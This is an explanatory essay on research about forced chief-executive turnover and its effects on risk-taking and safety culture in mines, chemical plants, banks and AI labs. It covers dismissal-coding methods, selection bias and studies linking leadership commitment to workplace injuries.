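# What forced leadership turnover does to safety culture in high-stakes organizations

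## Forced turnover, safety culture and the problem of cause

Forced turnover, or dismissal, occurs when an organization's board or owners make its leader leave. Business scholars have studied it for decades, mostly to learn why boards do it and how investors react. In mines, hospitals, airlines and chemical plants, where mistakes can kill people, a change of leader may also affect how carefully everyone else works. The same concern extends to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, whose chief executive returned within days of the board removing him in November 2023.

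It is hard to say whether dismissing leaders makes high-stakes organizations safer or more dangerous, because very few researchers have combined counts of dismissals with counts of accidents. Claims on the subject therefore differ in strength, depending on whether they are measurements, comparisons or inferences. A measurement compares, for example, injuries at the same mines before and after a new boss arrived. A comparison applies a finding from one setting to another, such as from hospitals to software companies, and its reliability depends on how similar the settings are. An inference is reasoning about what should follow that has not yet been tested against data.

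### Terms

A departure is forced if the board or owners insisted on it, however it is announced. In August 2024 Starbucks announced that its chief executive, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down." A regulatory filing the next day called it a termination without cause, according to *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), a study by exechange, a research firm that tracks why chief executives leave. His exit was also a leadership shock, meaning a sudden change at the top that staff had little time to prepare for. A leader's fatal heart attack is also a shock, though nobody forced the departure, and a board that forces out a leader with a year's notice gives staff time to prepare. Founder succession is the replacement of a founder as head of the organization, whether by choice, by force or by death.

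Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that decide how an organization treats danger when safety competes with output. If a refinery crew shuts down a unit because one gauge looks wrong, loses a day's production and expects no trouble for it, the refinery has a strong one. Safety climate is narrower and easier to measure. It is what staff say, when surveyed, about how much their managers really value safety. A hospital might ask its nurses whether their manager would back them for delaying an operation over a missing check, and find that 60% say yes. (Nurses who fear their manager may not be candid with a survey either, so the figure can flatter.)

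A safety process is a written internal procedure meant to prevent harm, such as an inspection, a test before release or a sign-off. For example, a mine may require a foreman to measure methane before every shift. Processes are convenient to study because they leave records, though a signed form does not prove that anyone took the reading.

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A safety framework is one kind of safety commitment, which is any public undertaking by a lab about safety, from a promise in a blog post to a legal duty.

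Much of the worry in all these settings is about tail risk, the risk of a rare but very damaging event. Changes in this risk are hard to detect. A chemical plant's yearly odds of an explosion could triple, from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, and the plant would still most likely run for decades without one. Researchers therefore count smaller, more frequent events, such as minor injuries or rule violations, and hope that these rise and fall with the danger of a disaster.

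### How researchers tell a firing from a retirement

Companies seldom announce a firing. US securities rules give a public company four business days to report that its chief executive has left, but do not require it to give a reason. About 31% of the announcements that exechange analyzed from 2017 to 2025 gave none. A company may also call a forced exit voluntary so that the departing leader keeps a severance package. Researchers therefore have to rely on circumstantial evidence to judge whether an exit was forced.

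The most transparent attempt to classify these departures is *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021). The S&P 1500 is an index of large, medium and small US public companies. Trained coders read news coverage and regulatory filings on each change of chief executive and put each departure into one of eight categories. Where the evidence was weak, the coders assumed the leader had left voluntarily, so the database probably misses some quiet firings. An independent coder who rechecked 200 cases agreed with the original label 87% of the time.

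| Code | Category | Departures, 2000–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death in office | 48 |
| 2 | Illness | 69 |
| 3 | Dismissal for job performance | 870 |
| 4 | Dismissal for personal conduct or breach of policy | 153 |
| 5 | Retirement | 2,193 |
| 6 | New opportunity elsewhere | 117 |
| 7 | Other, such as a merger or the end of an interim term | 649 |
| 8 | Missing information | 42 |

Codes 3 and 4 together account for 1,023 dismissals out of 4,141 departures. The team has since extended the data, and the October 2024 version of *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021) covers three decades.

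To judge whether a leader was fired, researchers look for direct signs of a dismissal, such as a report that the board forced the leader out, a sudden resignation amid poor results, or an early retirement during a slump. They also look for evidence against a dismissal, including the absence of features typical of a firing. Fired leaders usually go at once, leave the board too, and hand over to an interim chief, so a leader who stays for months to help a chosen successor probably was not fired. Death, serious illness, a merger or an equivalent job at another company also count against a dismissal.

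Halden Chemicals, an invented company, makes this announcement: "Maria Voss, 54, is stepping down today as chief executive and director to pursue other opportunities. Our finance director will serve as interim chief executive while the board conducts a search. We thank Maria for her contributions." Halden's share price had fallen 22% during Voss's 19 months in charge, and its main plant had leaked chlorine twice since the spring.

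The positive signs are the abrupt exit and the poor results before it. None of the negative signs is present, since Voss leaves immediately, gives up her board seat and has no permanent successor, and Halden mentions no illness, merger or specific new job. A coder using the eight categories would choose code 3. On exechange's scale, which gives a point for each of nine warning signs, Voss scores at least eight, the firm's threshold for counting a departure as forced. She gets points for short notice, short tenure, an unusual age for leaving, a weak share price, an opaque reason, difficult circumstances, an unsettled succession and the lack of any statement from her in the announcement.

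If Voss had stayed on the board until the autumn, some researchers would have classed her exit as voluntary, because they follow a common rule of thumb that boards do not keep people they have fired. That rule gave the wrong answer in the real case of Donald Peterson, who left as chief executive of Avaya, a telecommunications equipment company, in July 2006, when quarterly profit had dropped from $194 million a year before to $44 million. He remained chairman for about two months, and one earlier dataset lists his departure as voluntary. Gentry and colleagues dispute that label. They also dispute a voluntary label for Ray Irani of Occidental Petroleum, who was 75 and kept the chairmanship after large investors had pressed for change.

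Such disagreements are common. Gentry and colleagues took three datasets that other scholars had used in published work and compared their labels for the same departures. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Some of the disagreements came from errors, and others from different views on whether a leader who leaves after an arrest or a harassment complaint counts as dismissed.

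When two coders' labels correlate at only about 0.5, a study that relies on one of them can miss much of a real effect on safety. Suppose two coders each label 25 of the same 100 departures as dismissals, and agree on 15 of them. They give the same label in 80 cases out of 100, but the correlation is just 0.47, and 40% of the dismissals on each coder's list are ordinary departures on the other's. Now suppose that the second coder is right, that a real dismissal prevents two incidents a year, and that other departures change nothing. A researcher who uses the first coder's labels will find an average drop of 1.2 incidents a year among the supposed dismissals, 15 of which are real, and 0.27 among the other 75 departures, 10 of which are really dismissals. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.93, which is less than half the true effect.

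Code 3 also does not distinguish safety reasons for a dismissal from financial ones. Voss would fall under it whether Halden's board acted over the chlorine or the share price. Even a stated reason may be incomplete. Best Buy's chief executive, Brian Dunn, left in 2012 over his personal conduct, but sales had been falling for months, and Gentry and colleagues suggest that the board might have been more forgiving in better times.

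### How common dismissals are

In 2025, the firm exechange classed 39.8% of chief executive departures in the Russell 3000, an index of roughly the 3,000 largest US public companies, as forced. The share was 41.6% in 2024, the highest since the firm's records began in 2017, and about 33% over all nine years. These figures depend on the firm's scoring formula, which gives higher scores to departures with suspicious circumstances and so probably counts some unforced ones as forced.

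Official announcements, by contrast, make forced exits look rare. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June CEO Exits Ease to 138* (2026), from an outplacement firm that tallies announced departures, lists 920 CEO exits at US organizations in the first half of 2026. Of these, 11 are listed as "Terminated," compared with 255 as "Stepped Down" and 99 with no reason given. Adding every exit attributed to misconduct or to differences with the board brings the total to 32, or 3.5%. In a tally like this, the invented Maria Voss would appear under "Stepped Down" or "New Opportunity."

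| Source | Organizations and period | What counts as a dismissal | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentry and colleagues | S&P 1500 companies, 2000–2018 | Coders' judgment from news and filings | 25% |
| exechange | Russell 3000 companies, 2025 | Eight or more points out of ten | 39.8% |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | US companies, nonprofits and government bodies, January–June 2026 | "Terminated" as the stated reason | 1.2% |

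Most of the gap comes from how much each source relies on the announcement. The populations also differ, since most of the exits in the last row come from private companies, nonprofits and government, but that can hardly explain a gap of this size. The judged figures are the better guide for the question of safety.

Dismissals are still unusual at any one company. exechange counted 134 forced exits in 2024, or between 4% and 5% of the companies in the index. Gentry and colleagues put the rate at about 6% of company-years in their older sample.

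Total departures have since fallen. The 920 exits in the first half of 2026 were 26% fewer than a year earlier, and O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* counted 101 departures across major stock indices worldwide, the lowest first-half total in nine years of tracking. Both counts include retirements as well as firings, so they cannot show whether boards have become more lenient. Exits tied to allegations of professional misconduct have risen, however. *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024* (Ewen, 2026) reports 17 in the US through September 2026, compared with 5 in all of 2025 and 8 in 2024.

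### Why a fall in accidents may prove nothing

Dismissals are easier to count than their effects are to establish. Of 27 studies in two leading management journals that measured dismissal directly, Gentry and colleagues found only eight that treated it as a possible cause, and those mostly examined share prices and later performance. Any study of how dismissal affects safety must also deal with selection bias, the error of attributing to a dismissal effects that come from the problems that led to it.

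Suppose that each firm in a dangerous industry averages 10 recorded incidents a year, and that the number varies from year to year because of bad weather, faulty valves and luck. One firm has 16 incidents in a year, and its board dismisses the chief executive. The next year the bad luck does not recur and the firm is back to its normal 10, as it would have been under the old chief executive. A researcher who only compared the two years would wrongly credit the dismissal with a 37.5% fall in incidents.

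Statisticians call this drift back to normal "regression to the mean", and ordinary chance is enough to produce it. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of 10 a year at each firm, about one firm in 20 will record 16 or more in any given year by chance alone. Boards that react to bad years will therefore dismiss some leaders for bad luck, and most of those firms will then improve.

Real trouble often lasts. If half of the excess above normal carries over, the firm should expect 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 13 incidents the next year, and this fall of about 19% would still be wrongly credited to the dismissal in the naive study. The same method can also make a helpful dismissal look harmful. Suppose a firm's equipment is wearing out, so that incidents would climb from 16 to 20 whoever was in charge. A good successor who holds them to 18 has prevented two, but the before-and-after comparison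 shows a rise of 12.5% that would be blamed on the dismissal.

There is good evidence that dismissals follow financial trouble. In Gentry and colleagues' data, a company with stock returns at the 25th percentile for its industry was 52% more likely to dismiss its chief executive than one at the 75th. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) reports a similar pattern for departures of every kind. In 2025, 18% of the worst-performing quarter of Russell 3000 companies changed chief executive, compared with 11% of the whole index. It is fairly safe to infer from these figures that boards also react to accidents. Financial trouble can also distort safety results by itself, because a company short of money may have cut its maintenance budget before the board acts.

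### Comparing firms that had the same bad year

The most direct remedy is to compare firms that dismissed their leader with firms that had equal trouble but kept theirs. Suppose 100 firms each had 16 incidents in a year, and 40 of them dismissed the chief executive. The researcher takes the change in incidents at those 40 firms and subtracts the change at the other 60. If both groups return to 10, the estimated effect is (10 − 16) − (10 − 16) = 0, and the spurious 37.5% drop disappears. If the firms with new leaders fall to 9 instead, the estimate is that each dismissal prevented one incident a year.

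This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same path without a dismissal, and boards know things that researchers do not. Perhaps the 40 boards acted because they had discovered hidden damage that would have kept their firms at 16 incidents a year, while the other 60 firms had merely been unlucky and fell back to 10 without a dismissal. If the successors then bring the count down to 13, they have prevented three incidents a year. But the comparison gives (13 − 16) − (10 − 16) = +3, so the dismissals appear to have caused harm even though they helped. Matching firms on more characteristics, such as age of equipment, past fines or share price, reduces this bias but cannot account for what only the directors knew.

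### Sudden deaths and hospitalizations

Another approach is to use a natural experiment, an event outside the organization's control that lets researchers estimate cause and effect. A chief executive's death in a car crash, for example, is not caused by the plant's poor performance. Firms that lose a leader this way should therefore be similar, on average, to firms that do not, so a later difference in incidents can fairly be attributed to the loss. Researchers can use hospitalizations in the same way, and because the leader usually comes back, they can also check whether anything that changed during the absence changes back. *Communication Within Firms*, a study of what happens to communication inside companies when the chief executive changes, cites studies of both kinds, including Johnson and colleagues (1985) on sudden executive deaths and Bennedsen, Perez-Gonzalez and Wolfenzon (2020)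 on hospitalizations.

The weakness is that deaths in office are rare. Gentry and colleagues recorded 48 in 19 years, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas listed 4 among the 920 exits in the first half of 2026. In the earlier example of firms with 10 incidents a year, chance alone gives the change from one year to the next a standard deviation of about 4.5 (the square root of 10 + 10). Across 48 firms, the average change has a standard error of 4.5 / √48, or 0.65. By the usual rule, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. Here that is about 1.8 incidents, or 18%, and the study could easily miss a much smaller change. Few of the 48 companies would have been running mines or refineries. If ten were, the threshold for a study of those ten would be about 40%.

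A second limit of studying deaths, which more data would not fix, is that a death does not carry the judgment that a firing does. When a board fires a leader, staff learn what it will not tolerate, or think they do, and may start to report problems more freely or to hide them. The successor arrives with instructions to change something. Managers close to the old chief wonder whether they are next, and some leave first. A death brings grief and confusion, but nobody is to blame for it, and the successor may feel bound to carry on the predecessor's plans. Deaths also happen at ordinary firms in ordinary times, whereas boards fire leaders mostly in bad times. So a study of deaths can show how much an organization depends on its leader, but not what the remaining staff learn when a leader is fired for an accident or for delaying a product over safety.

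### Changes in the supply of successors

Some boards want to dismiss their chief executive but have no replacement. If an outside event makes more candidates available, a few of these boards will go ahead with the dismissal, for reasons unrelated to their own safety record. Changes to laws on non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival, can have this effect, and Ewens and Marx use such changes to study the replacement of start-up founders.

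Suppose one state stops enforcing these agreements and a similar state keeps enforcing them. In the first state, 8% of firms now dismiss their chief executive each year, compared with 4% in the second, and the average number of incidents per firm is 9.9, compared with 10. The first state has four more dismissals and ten fewer incidents per 100 firms, so each extra dismissal prevented 10 / 4 = 2.5 incidents.

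The great advantage of this design is that it studies real dismissals rather than deaths, but it needs a very large sample. Even with 1,000 firms in each state, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.14 incidents between the two averages, which is larger than the gap in the example. The design also assumes that the new law affects safety only through dismissals. That is doubtful, because the same law frees experienced engineers and safety inspectors to leave for a rival, which may make a plant more dangerous. Finally, the estimate applies only to boards that were undecided about a dismissal. Where a disaster has made a dismissal certain, a few more candidates on the market make no difference.

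### Routes from the boardroom to the shop floor

None of these designs shows how a leader's dismissal could affect a maintenance crew or a team of software testers. Several mechanisms are plausible, but all are inferences at this point, and each could increase or reduce safety.

The most obvious is the successor's own choices. A new chief executive sets budgets, targets and deadlines, and can pay for a second inspection team or cancel it. Much may depend on whether the board promotes someone from within the organization or hires from outside. An insider knows which alarms matter but may share the habits that led to the trouble, while an outsider may notice those habits but not know which alarms matter. Outside hires made up 33% of new chief executives at S&P 500 companies in 2025, up from 18% the year before, according to The Conference Board.

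Forced turnover can also change what staff tell their leaders. People report bad news to superiors they trust, and a dismissal breaks some of those relationships. An engineer who used to phone the chief executive about a cracked pipe may not know whom to call, or may wait to see how the new boss treats people who report problems. If the old boss punished them, a dismissal could instead prompt staff to raise complaints they had withheld for years. Recorded incidents would then jump while the plant became safer, which could mislead any study that relies on staff reports.

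Other people also leave after a leader is forced out. Some follow the leader, some lose a power struggle, and others are recruited elsewhere. Gentry and colleagues list the effect of a dismissal on later voluntary exits by other executives as an unanswered question. Who leaves matters a great deal for safety, because a company can replace a sales director in a few months, but perhaps not the only person who remembers why a valve has to stay shut.

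Finally, a dismissal may change how strictly managers enforce rules that stay the same on paper. In a mine where the handbook still requires a methane check and the foreman still signs the form, the dismissal may affect whether anyone stops the shift when the reading is high, and whether that person is thanked or reprimanded. Inspection records, overdue repairs and the number of times staff halted work would show this change sooner than accident counts, which may not show it at all.

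## Risk-taking after a chief executive is dismissed

Most research on risk after a dismissal comes from finance and measures money rather than injuries. Share prices swing more after a forced exit, while successors often buy fewer companies and close more operations. Any conclusion about safety drawn from these measurements is an inference, partly because researchers use "risk" to mean three different things.

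Volatility is how much a company's share price moves from day to day. Strategic risk-taking is a willingness to spend money on projects with uncertain results, such as acquisitions, new factories or research. Physical danger is the chance that the organization's work will injure people or cause a disaster.

Strategic risk, physical danger and volatility can move in different directions. Suppose Halden Chemicals, the invented company that parted with Maria Voss, hires an outsider who cancels a $300 million factory and halves the number of pipe inspections. Strategic risk falls because Halden has less money committed to an uncertain project. Physical danger rises because corroded pipes stay in use longer. Volatility may also rise because investors cannot tell what the new chief executive will do next.

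### Share prices swing more after a forced exit

In *The Impact of CEO Turnover on Equity Volatility*, Clayton, Hartzell and Rosenberg (2003) studied 872 changes of chief executive at large US companies from 1979 to 1995. They counted 152 as forced, either because the departure was announced as forced or because the chief executive was under 60 and did not leave for health reasons or to join another firm.

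The researchers measured volatility as the standard deviation of a company's daily stock returns over 250 trading days, or about a year. They compared the year after the announcement with a baseline year that ended about 12 months before it. At firms heading for a dismissal, volatility was already climbing between the baseline year and the announcement. To reduce selection bias, the researchers adjusted for market-wide swings and for two other firms of similar size, one with similar stock returns before the departure and one with a similar change in volatility.

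| Departure and successor | Cases | Rise in first year | Rise in second year | Rise in third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced, outside successor | 85 | 24% | 15% | 8% (not significant) |
| Forced, inside successor | 67 | 23% | 28% | 6% (not significant) |
| Voluntary, outside successor | 95 | 14% | 16% | 3% (not significant) |
| Voluntary, inside successor | 625 | 10% | 12% | 6% |

These estimates also adjust for how profitable the firm was before the change. Without that adjustment, the first-year rises are 17% and 19% after forced exits, and 9% and 2% after voluntary ones. At the average firm that dismissed its leader, a 17% rise would take annual volatility from 33% to about 39%, and the typical daily movement in the share price from about 2.1% to 2.5%.

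Clayton and colleagues tested three explanations. The "scapegoat" hypothesis is that boards fire unlucky leaders to keep future ones working hard. The successor is no better or worse, so volatility should not change. Volatility rose after every kind of departure, which counts against this hypothesis. The "ability" hypothesis is that investors are unsure how good the new leader is, and less sure about an outsider. The "strategy" hypothesis is that investors learn from a firing that the board wants a new direction, but not which one.

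The last two together fit the results fairly well. After a retirement, the strategy usually continues and the main unknown is the successor's skill, so outsiders bring a larger rise in volatility than insiders. After a firing, the strategy itself is in doubt, and an insider's record under the old one is a poor guide. Clayton and colleagues found no significant difference between inside and outside successors in these cases. Promoting from within after a firing may therefore do little to calm investors, though its effect on the people who run the plant may be different.

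Volatility can rise without the company becoming more reckless. Clayton and colleagues also found that, in the year after a change of leader, a given gap between quarterly earnings and analysts' forecasts moved the share price about twice as much as it had two years before the change. Investors were learning about an unfamiliar leader and gave each piece of news more weight. Companies that had dismissed their chief executive were, if anything, cutting back. Their assets shrank by 3% after inflation between the year before the exit and two years after it, while assets grew by 13% at firms with voluntary departures.

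A firing may reveal that the company is in worse shape than investors thought, and this news, rather than the new leader, may make the share price more volatile. That explanation is hard to rule out. Volatility still rose by 20% to 21% after forced exits once the researchers adjusted for later changes in assets, sales and income, but those measures would not capture everything the directors knew.

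### Successors make better deals and close more operations

Acquisitions show strategic choices more closely, because each one is a large, dated decision by a particular leader. *Does Firing a CEO Pay Off?* (Alexandridis, Doukas and Mavis, 2019) examined deals that US companies made between 1989 and 2016, within five years of a change of chief executive. The sample included 226 dismissals. In 110 of these cases, both the dismissed leader and the successor made acquisitions, with 270 deals by the dismissed leaders and 194 by their successors.

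The dismissed leaders' acquisitions lost the buyer's shareholders an average of 0.88% over the three days around the announcement, while their successors' acquisitions gained them 1.59%. These figures are abnormal returns, meaning the movement in the buyer's share price beyond what would be expected from the wider market's movement. The improvement was greatest for purchases of publicly listed companies, where an average loss of 3.53% became a small gain.

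To test whether the improvement was just regression to the mean, Alexandridis and colleagues matched the dismissals with voluntary departures at companies that had similar deal records and leaders. The successors to fired leaders still did better, by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points depending on the method. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but boards that fire someone may also start to supervise deals more closely, which would make the directors partly responsible for it. The improvement was larger at companies with more independent boards, which is consistent with either closer supervision or a better choice of successor.

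The successors also seem to have been more restrained. Just over half (116 of 226) made no qualifying acquisition in up to five years. Part of this contrast with their predecessors comes from the sample, which includes only dismissed leaders who had made sizable acquisitions. Successors who did buy companies were much less likely to pay entirely in their own company's shares.

Successors also closed or disposed of more of the business. About 50% of the companies reported income or losses from discontinued operations in the five years after a dismissal, compared with 21% in the five years before. There is little direct evidence that new leaders undo their predecessors' mistakes. Alexandridis and colleagues found only six cases in which a successor sold a subsidiary that the dismissed leader had bought, and the number of large asset sales hardly changed, from 78 before the dismissals to 74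 after.

Not all successors hold back. *Investor Myopia and CEO Turnover* reports that firms with short-term investors spent more on fixed assets under new chief executives than similar companies in their industry did, while their research spending did not change significantly. A new leader's spending probably depends a good deal on who monitors the company and what they want.

None of these studies recorded what happened inside the plants. Closing an old chemical works removes its hazards for good, but managers may spend very little on maintaining one they expect to close. Abnormal returns measure what investors thought of a deal, so a takeover that saved money by merging two safety departments could count as a success.

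### Rivals become more cautious

A dismissal can also change behavior at companies that did not fire anyone. Connelly, Li and colleagues found in *CEO dismissal* (2020) that chief executives took fewer strategic risks after a direct competitor fired its leader. They studied dismissals at S&P 1500 companies using synthetic controls, which combine several unaffected firms into a blend that resembles the affected firm before the event. The estimated effect is the difference that emerges between the two afterwards.

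The proposed explanation is that chief executives compare themselves with their counterparts at similar companies, and when one of those counterparts is fired, they fear they could be next. They then take fewer risks because they could lose their jobs if one goes badly. Connelly and colleagues found support for this explanation in a separate experiment with senior executives. They excluded dismissals for misconduct, reasoning that leaders who had done nothing wrong would not feel threatened by them.

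According to Harbert College's *Research* (2020), a summary from Connelly's own university, worried leaders cut research, acquisitions and capital spending, among other things. The reaction was weaker where the two companies sold different products or where rules such as staggered board elections protected the chief executive from shareholders.

The later study *Spillover effects of CEO performance-induced removal on competitor CEOs' firms' financial policies* (Saif-Ur-Rehman, Hussainey and Khan, 2023), which covers S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2018, confirms only part of this. After a competitor removed its leader for poor performance, companies' capital spending fell significantly, but their research spending did not change significantly. Profitability and dividends rose. The fall in capital spending therefore looks like the firmer result, and it matters most for physical safety because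 capital budgets pay for replacing old boilers, pumps and ventilation systems as well as for new ventures. A leader who postpones both may make a plant more dangerous while appearing prudent by a financial measure.

These spillovers also complicate the comparisons that researchers use to study dismissals. If firms cut capital spending by 10% after firing a leader, and their rivals respond by cutting it by 4%, a researcher who uses the rivals as the comparison group will estimate an effect of 6 percentage points instead of 10. Using firms from other industries avoids this problem, but they are less similar to the firms that dismissed their leaders.

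### What a succession plan changes

If a sudden exit does harm mainly by creating uncertainty, succession planning should reduce that harm. Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li (2022), in *CEO Succession Roulette*, tested this on 3,280 changes of chief executive at US public companies between 1994 and 2010. They counted a company as having a plan only if it had disclosed one at least a year before the change and referred to it when the change came, which was true in 12.9% of cases.

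These plans describe a process, including who assesses candidates, what skills the company needs and when the board reviews succession. They do not usually name an heir or state what would get a leader fired. Pfizer first disclosed its procedures in 1998 and followed them when it replaced Hank McKinnell in 2006.

Companies with a succession plan had lower volatility in the successor's first year. Most of the decline in their volatility came in that year, while at other companies it continued to fall in the second and third. Cvijanović and colleagues suggest that a published plan gives investors a head start because they already know what the board was looking for. Volatility was also lower when the company explained the change and when the outgoing leader stayed on in another role. After a dismissal, the board can usually explain the change but usually can't rely on the former leader's continued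 help.

At companies with succession plans, the share of departures that were forced was 6.6 percentage points lower, and the use of interim chiefs was 7.1 points lower. Successors also tended to last longer, especially those who followed a dismissal. Companies with plans were no more likely than others to promote an insider.

Well-run companies may be more likely to write plans, and may be calmer for other reasons. Companies with plans were larger and had more independent directors. Cvijanović and colleagues therefore compared 427 changes at companies with plans with 1,103 at companies that had no plan but looked equally likely to have one, and the results held. This comparison accounts for differences that appear in public filings, but not for others, such as a chairman's skill in handling a crisis.

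The reduced use of interim chiefs may be the most useful of these results for a hazardous organization. A temporary leader may hesitate to stop production for a month or approve an expensive repair, and staff may wait for a permanent leader before asking for either. One can reasonably infer that a succession plan shortens such delays, though Cvijanović and colleagues did not study safety decisions.

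### Evidence from banks

Banks offer the most direct measures of risk-taking because lending is their business, and outsiders can see both how much they lend and how much they expect to lose. Banks must report their loan-loss provisions, the money they set aside for loans they expect borrowers not to repay.

The cleanest evidence comes from retirements. In *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019) studied 79 changes of chief executive at banks owned by the Indian government, whose leaders must leave at the retirement age for government employees. This is a natural experiment because the leader's age, not the bank's performance, determines the date of departure. Provisions rose by 8.5% relative to income in the new leader's first quarter, and lending fell by 7% during the transition year.

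Sarkar and colleagues concluded that the new leaders lent less and set aside more for losses to protect themselves, because they could not tell which of the old loans were dangerous. The new leaders do not seem to have exaggerated inherited losses, as some do so that they can blame the predecessor and report better profits later, because the extra provisions mostly reflected loans that did later go bad. Two findings also count against the idea that they were exposing bad loans their predecessors had hidden. The fall in lending did not come from cutting off failing borrowers, and share prices dropped by 1.7% around the first results, whereas investors usually welcome honest accounts.

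The same researchers found no such change at government-owned companies outside banking. They attribute the difference to a bank's condition being harder for a newcomer to judge than an ordinary company's. The banking result is therefore a weak basis for predicting what a new leader will do at a mine or a factory. It also comes from orderly retirements rather than dismissals.

Evidence on dismissals is less clear but points in a similar direction. Chen (2020), in *Does Independent Industry Expertise Improve Board Effectiveness?*, examined 173 changes of chief executive at banks from 1995 to 2010, of which 70 were forced. Independent directors with experience in finance generally encouraged banks to take more risk, but after a forced exit, banks with more of these directors took less risk. Chen argues that expert directors recognize when a bank needs to restore its stability and can supervise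 the new chief executive while it does so. If so, the effect of a dismissal on risk-taking depends on the board's expertise as well as on the dismissal itself.

During the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the US government put money into 211 of the country's 453 listed banks. Economists had worried that rescued banks would take more risks because they expected another rescue if they lost. *Bank risk after bailouts*, an ESCP Business School summary of research by Pramuan Bunkanwanicha, Alberta Di Giuli and Federica Salvade, reports that risk rose only at rescued banks that kept their chief executive and fell at those that replaced theirs. The researchers suspect that banks replaced their leaders once they could no longer count on political help and needed to become safer. If so, the new leaders may have been carrying out the owners' earlier decision to reduce risk.

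Even in banking, risk can be hard to measure. The study of the rescues used provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loan losses, as one measure of risk, so a rise would count as a sign of danger. Sarkar and colleagues treated a rise as a sign of caution. Either can be right, because a bank may set aside more money when it makes worse loans or when it becomes more honest about old ones. *Do New Brooms Sweep Clean?*, a study of Taiwanese banks, found that leaders who took over after a forced exit raised provisions and wrote off more bad loans, while those who took over after a voluntary exit only raised provisions. Some of the apparent risk after a dismissal therefore probably comes from old bad loans that the bank has only just recognized in its accounts.

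### From financial risk to physical danger

These results suggest that successors to fired leaders are often careful with the company's money, but they don't show that successors are careful about physical safety. Zhu (2019) found that some bank successors who had already been chief executives elsewhere raised profits by reporting lower operating expenses, not by taking more risk. Zhu attributes the lower expenses to earnings manipulation. In a refinery, operating expenses include inspections, training and routine maintenance. A successor who actually cut them would also raise profits with no visible increase in financial risk.

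Investors would be unlikely to see the danger in Halden's share price. Suppose the shares have an annual volatility of 33% and an explosion would reduce their price by 30%. The cut in inspections raises the yearly chance of an explosion from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. The extra risk adds 0.002 × 0.30² = 0.00018 to the variance of yearly returns, which was 0.33² = 0.1089. Volatility therefore rises from 33% to about 33.03%, whereas Clayton and colleagues' estimate implies a rise to 39% after an ordinary dismissal. The increase would not appear at all in a year without an explosion.

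The fear of losing the job may not help much either, because it gives a chief executive much more reason to avoid a bad acquisition than to pay for inspections. A bad acquisition can embarrass a chief executive within months. But if Halden's new leader stays for five years, the chance of an explosion in that time is only about 1.5%, even at the higher odds, while the savings on inspections arrive every year.

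When a board fires a chief executive over an accident, the successor knows that the directors will not forgive another one. The self-protection that Sarkar and colleagues saw in banks could then lead to more inspections rather than fewer. If the board fired the predecessor over weak profits, the same instinct would favor cutting costs. Financial data cannot distinguish between these outcomes. Testing for them requires counts of hazards, such as the mine violations most likely to lead to a disaster.

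## How a change of chief executive reaches front-line work

Chief executives rarely meet the people most likely to get hurt at work, so they influence injuries mostly through other managers. Suppose the new chief executive of the fictional Halden Chemicals opens every Monday meeting by asking about output and never asks about overdue repairs. The plant director notices and starts asking shift supervisors only about output too. A supervisor with a leaking pump must choose between stopping the line and meeting the day's target, and knows the director will ask about the target. An operator who sees the line kept running concludes that leaks are not urgent and does not report the next one.

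Nobody in this example has changed a written rule. Researchers have used surveys to measure each link in such a chain, and others have compared injury rates under different kinds of chief executive. Far fewer have followed the same firms through a change of leader, and their samples included too few dismissals to draw many conclusions about dismissals in particular.

### The chain from chief executive to worker

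Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016), in *Safety in the C-Suite*, traced the chain from chief executives to front-line employees in 54 organizations in Saskatchewan, Canada. They surveyed 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 front-line employees. Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*, a summary for safety professionals, report that the organizations had between 15 and 3,085 employees, and that 43% were in the public sector and another 20% were manufacturers.

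Senior managers rated the chief executive, supervisors rated senior management, and front-line employees rated their supervisors and reported their own injuries. If front-line employees had rated all three levels, an unhappy worker who gave everyone low marks could have created a false link between bad leaders and injuries.

Chief executives whom senior managers rated as ethical were more likely to show a commitment to safety. Where they did, supervisors saw more commitment from senior management as a whole. Where supervisors saw that commitment, employees reported more support for safety from their own supervisors, and employees with supportive supervisors reported fewer injuries.

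The commitment that senior managers rated was fairly concrete. Tucker and Germain list ten behaviors, such as considering safety when setting production schedules, weighing safety records in promotions, and giving safety staff the power to do their jobs. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Safety, from the top*, Tucker said the chief executive's conversations with senior managers mattered most, because they show how safety ranks against production and profit. Germain, an executive at the compensation board that funded the research, added that strong beliefs at the top do not necessarily spread through the organization without follow-up.

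Results from the larger project behind the study suggest how much of a chief executive's influence reaches front-line work. *Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016) reports results for 65 organizations that answered questions about lost-time injuries, those that keep someone off work. The chief executive's commitment to safety correlated at 0.63 with top management's commitment and at −0.33 with lost-time injuries. Top management's commitment correlated at −0.54 with the same injuries. If the chief executive's influence passed entirely through top management, its expected correlation with injuries would be 0.63 × −0.54, or −0.34, which is very close to the observed −0.33.

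A correlation of −0.33 is modest. Even if the whole relationship is causal, differences between chief executives would explain only about 11% (0.33 squared) of the variation in lost-time injuries between organizations. The relationship may not be entirely causal. A good safety record can make a leader look committed, and most of the participating organizations had signed a public safety charter, so they were not typical. In a larger group of 102 organizations, Tucker found no relationship between leadership and minor injuries.

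Tucker also surveyed 31 organizations twice, about a year apart. Those with more committed chief executives in the first survey tended to have fewer lost-time injuries in the second. The correlation was −0.35, which fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The analysis did not adjust for injuries in the first year, so organizations that were safe all along could produce the same pattern whatever their leaders did.

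### What may survive a new leader

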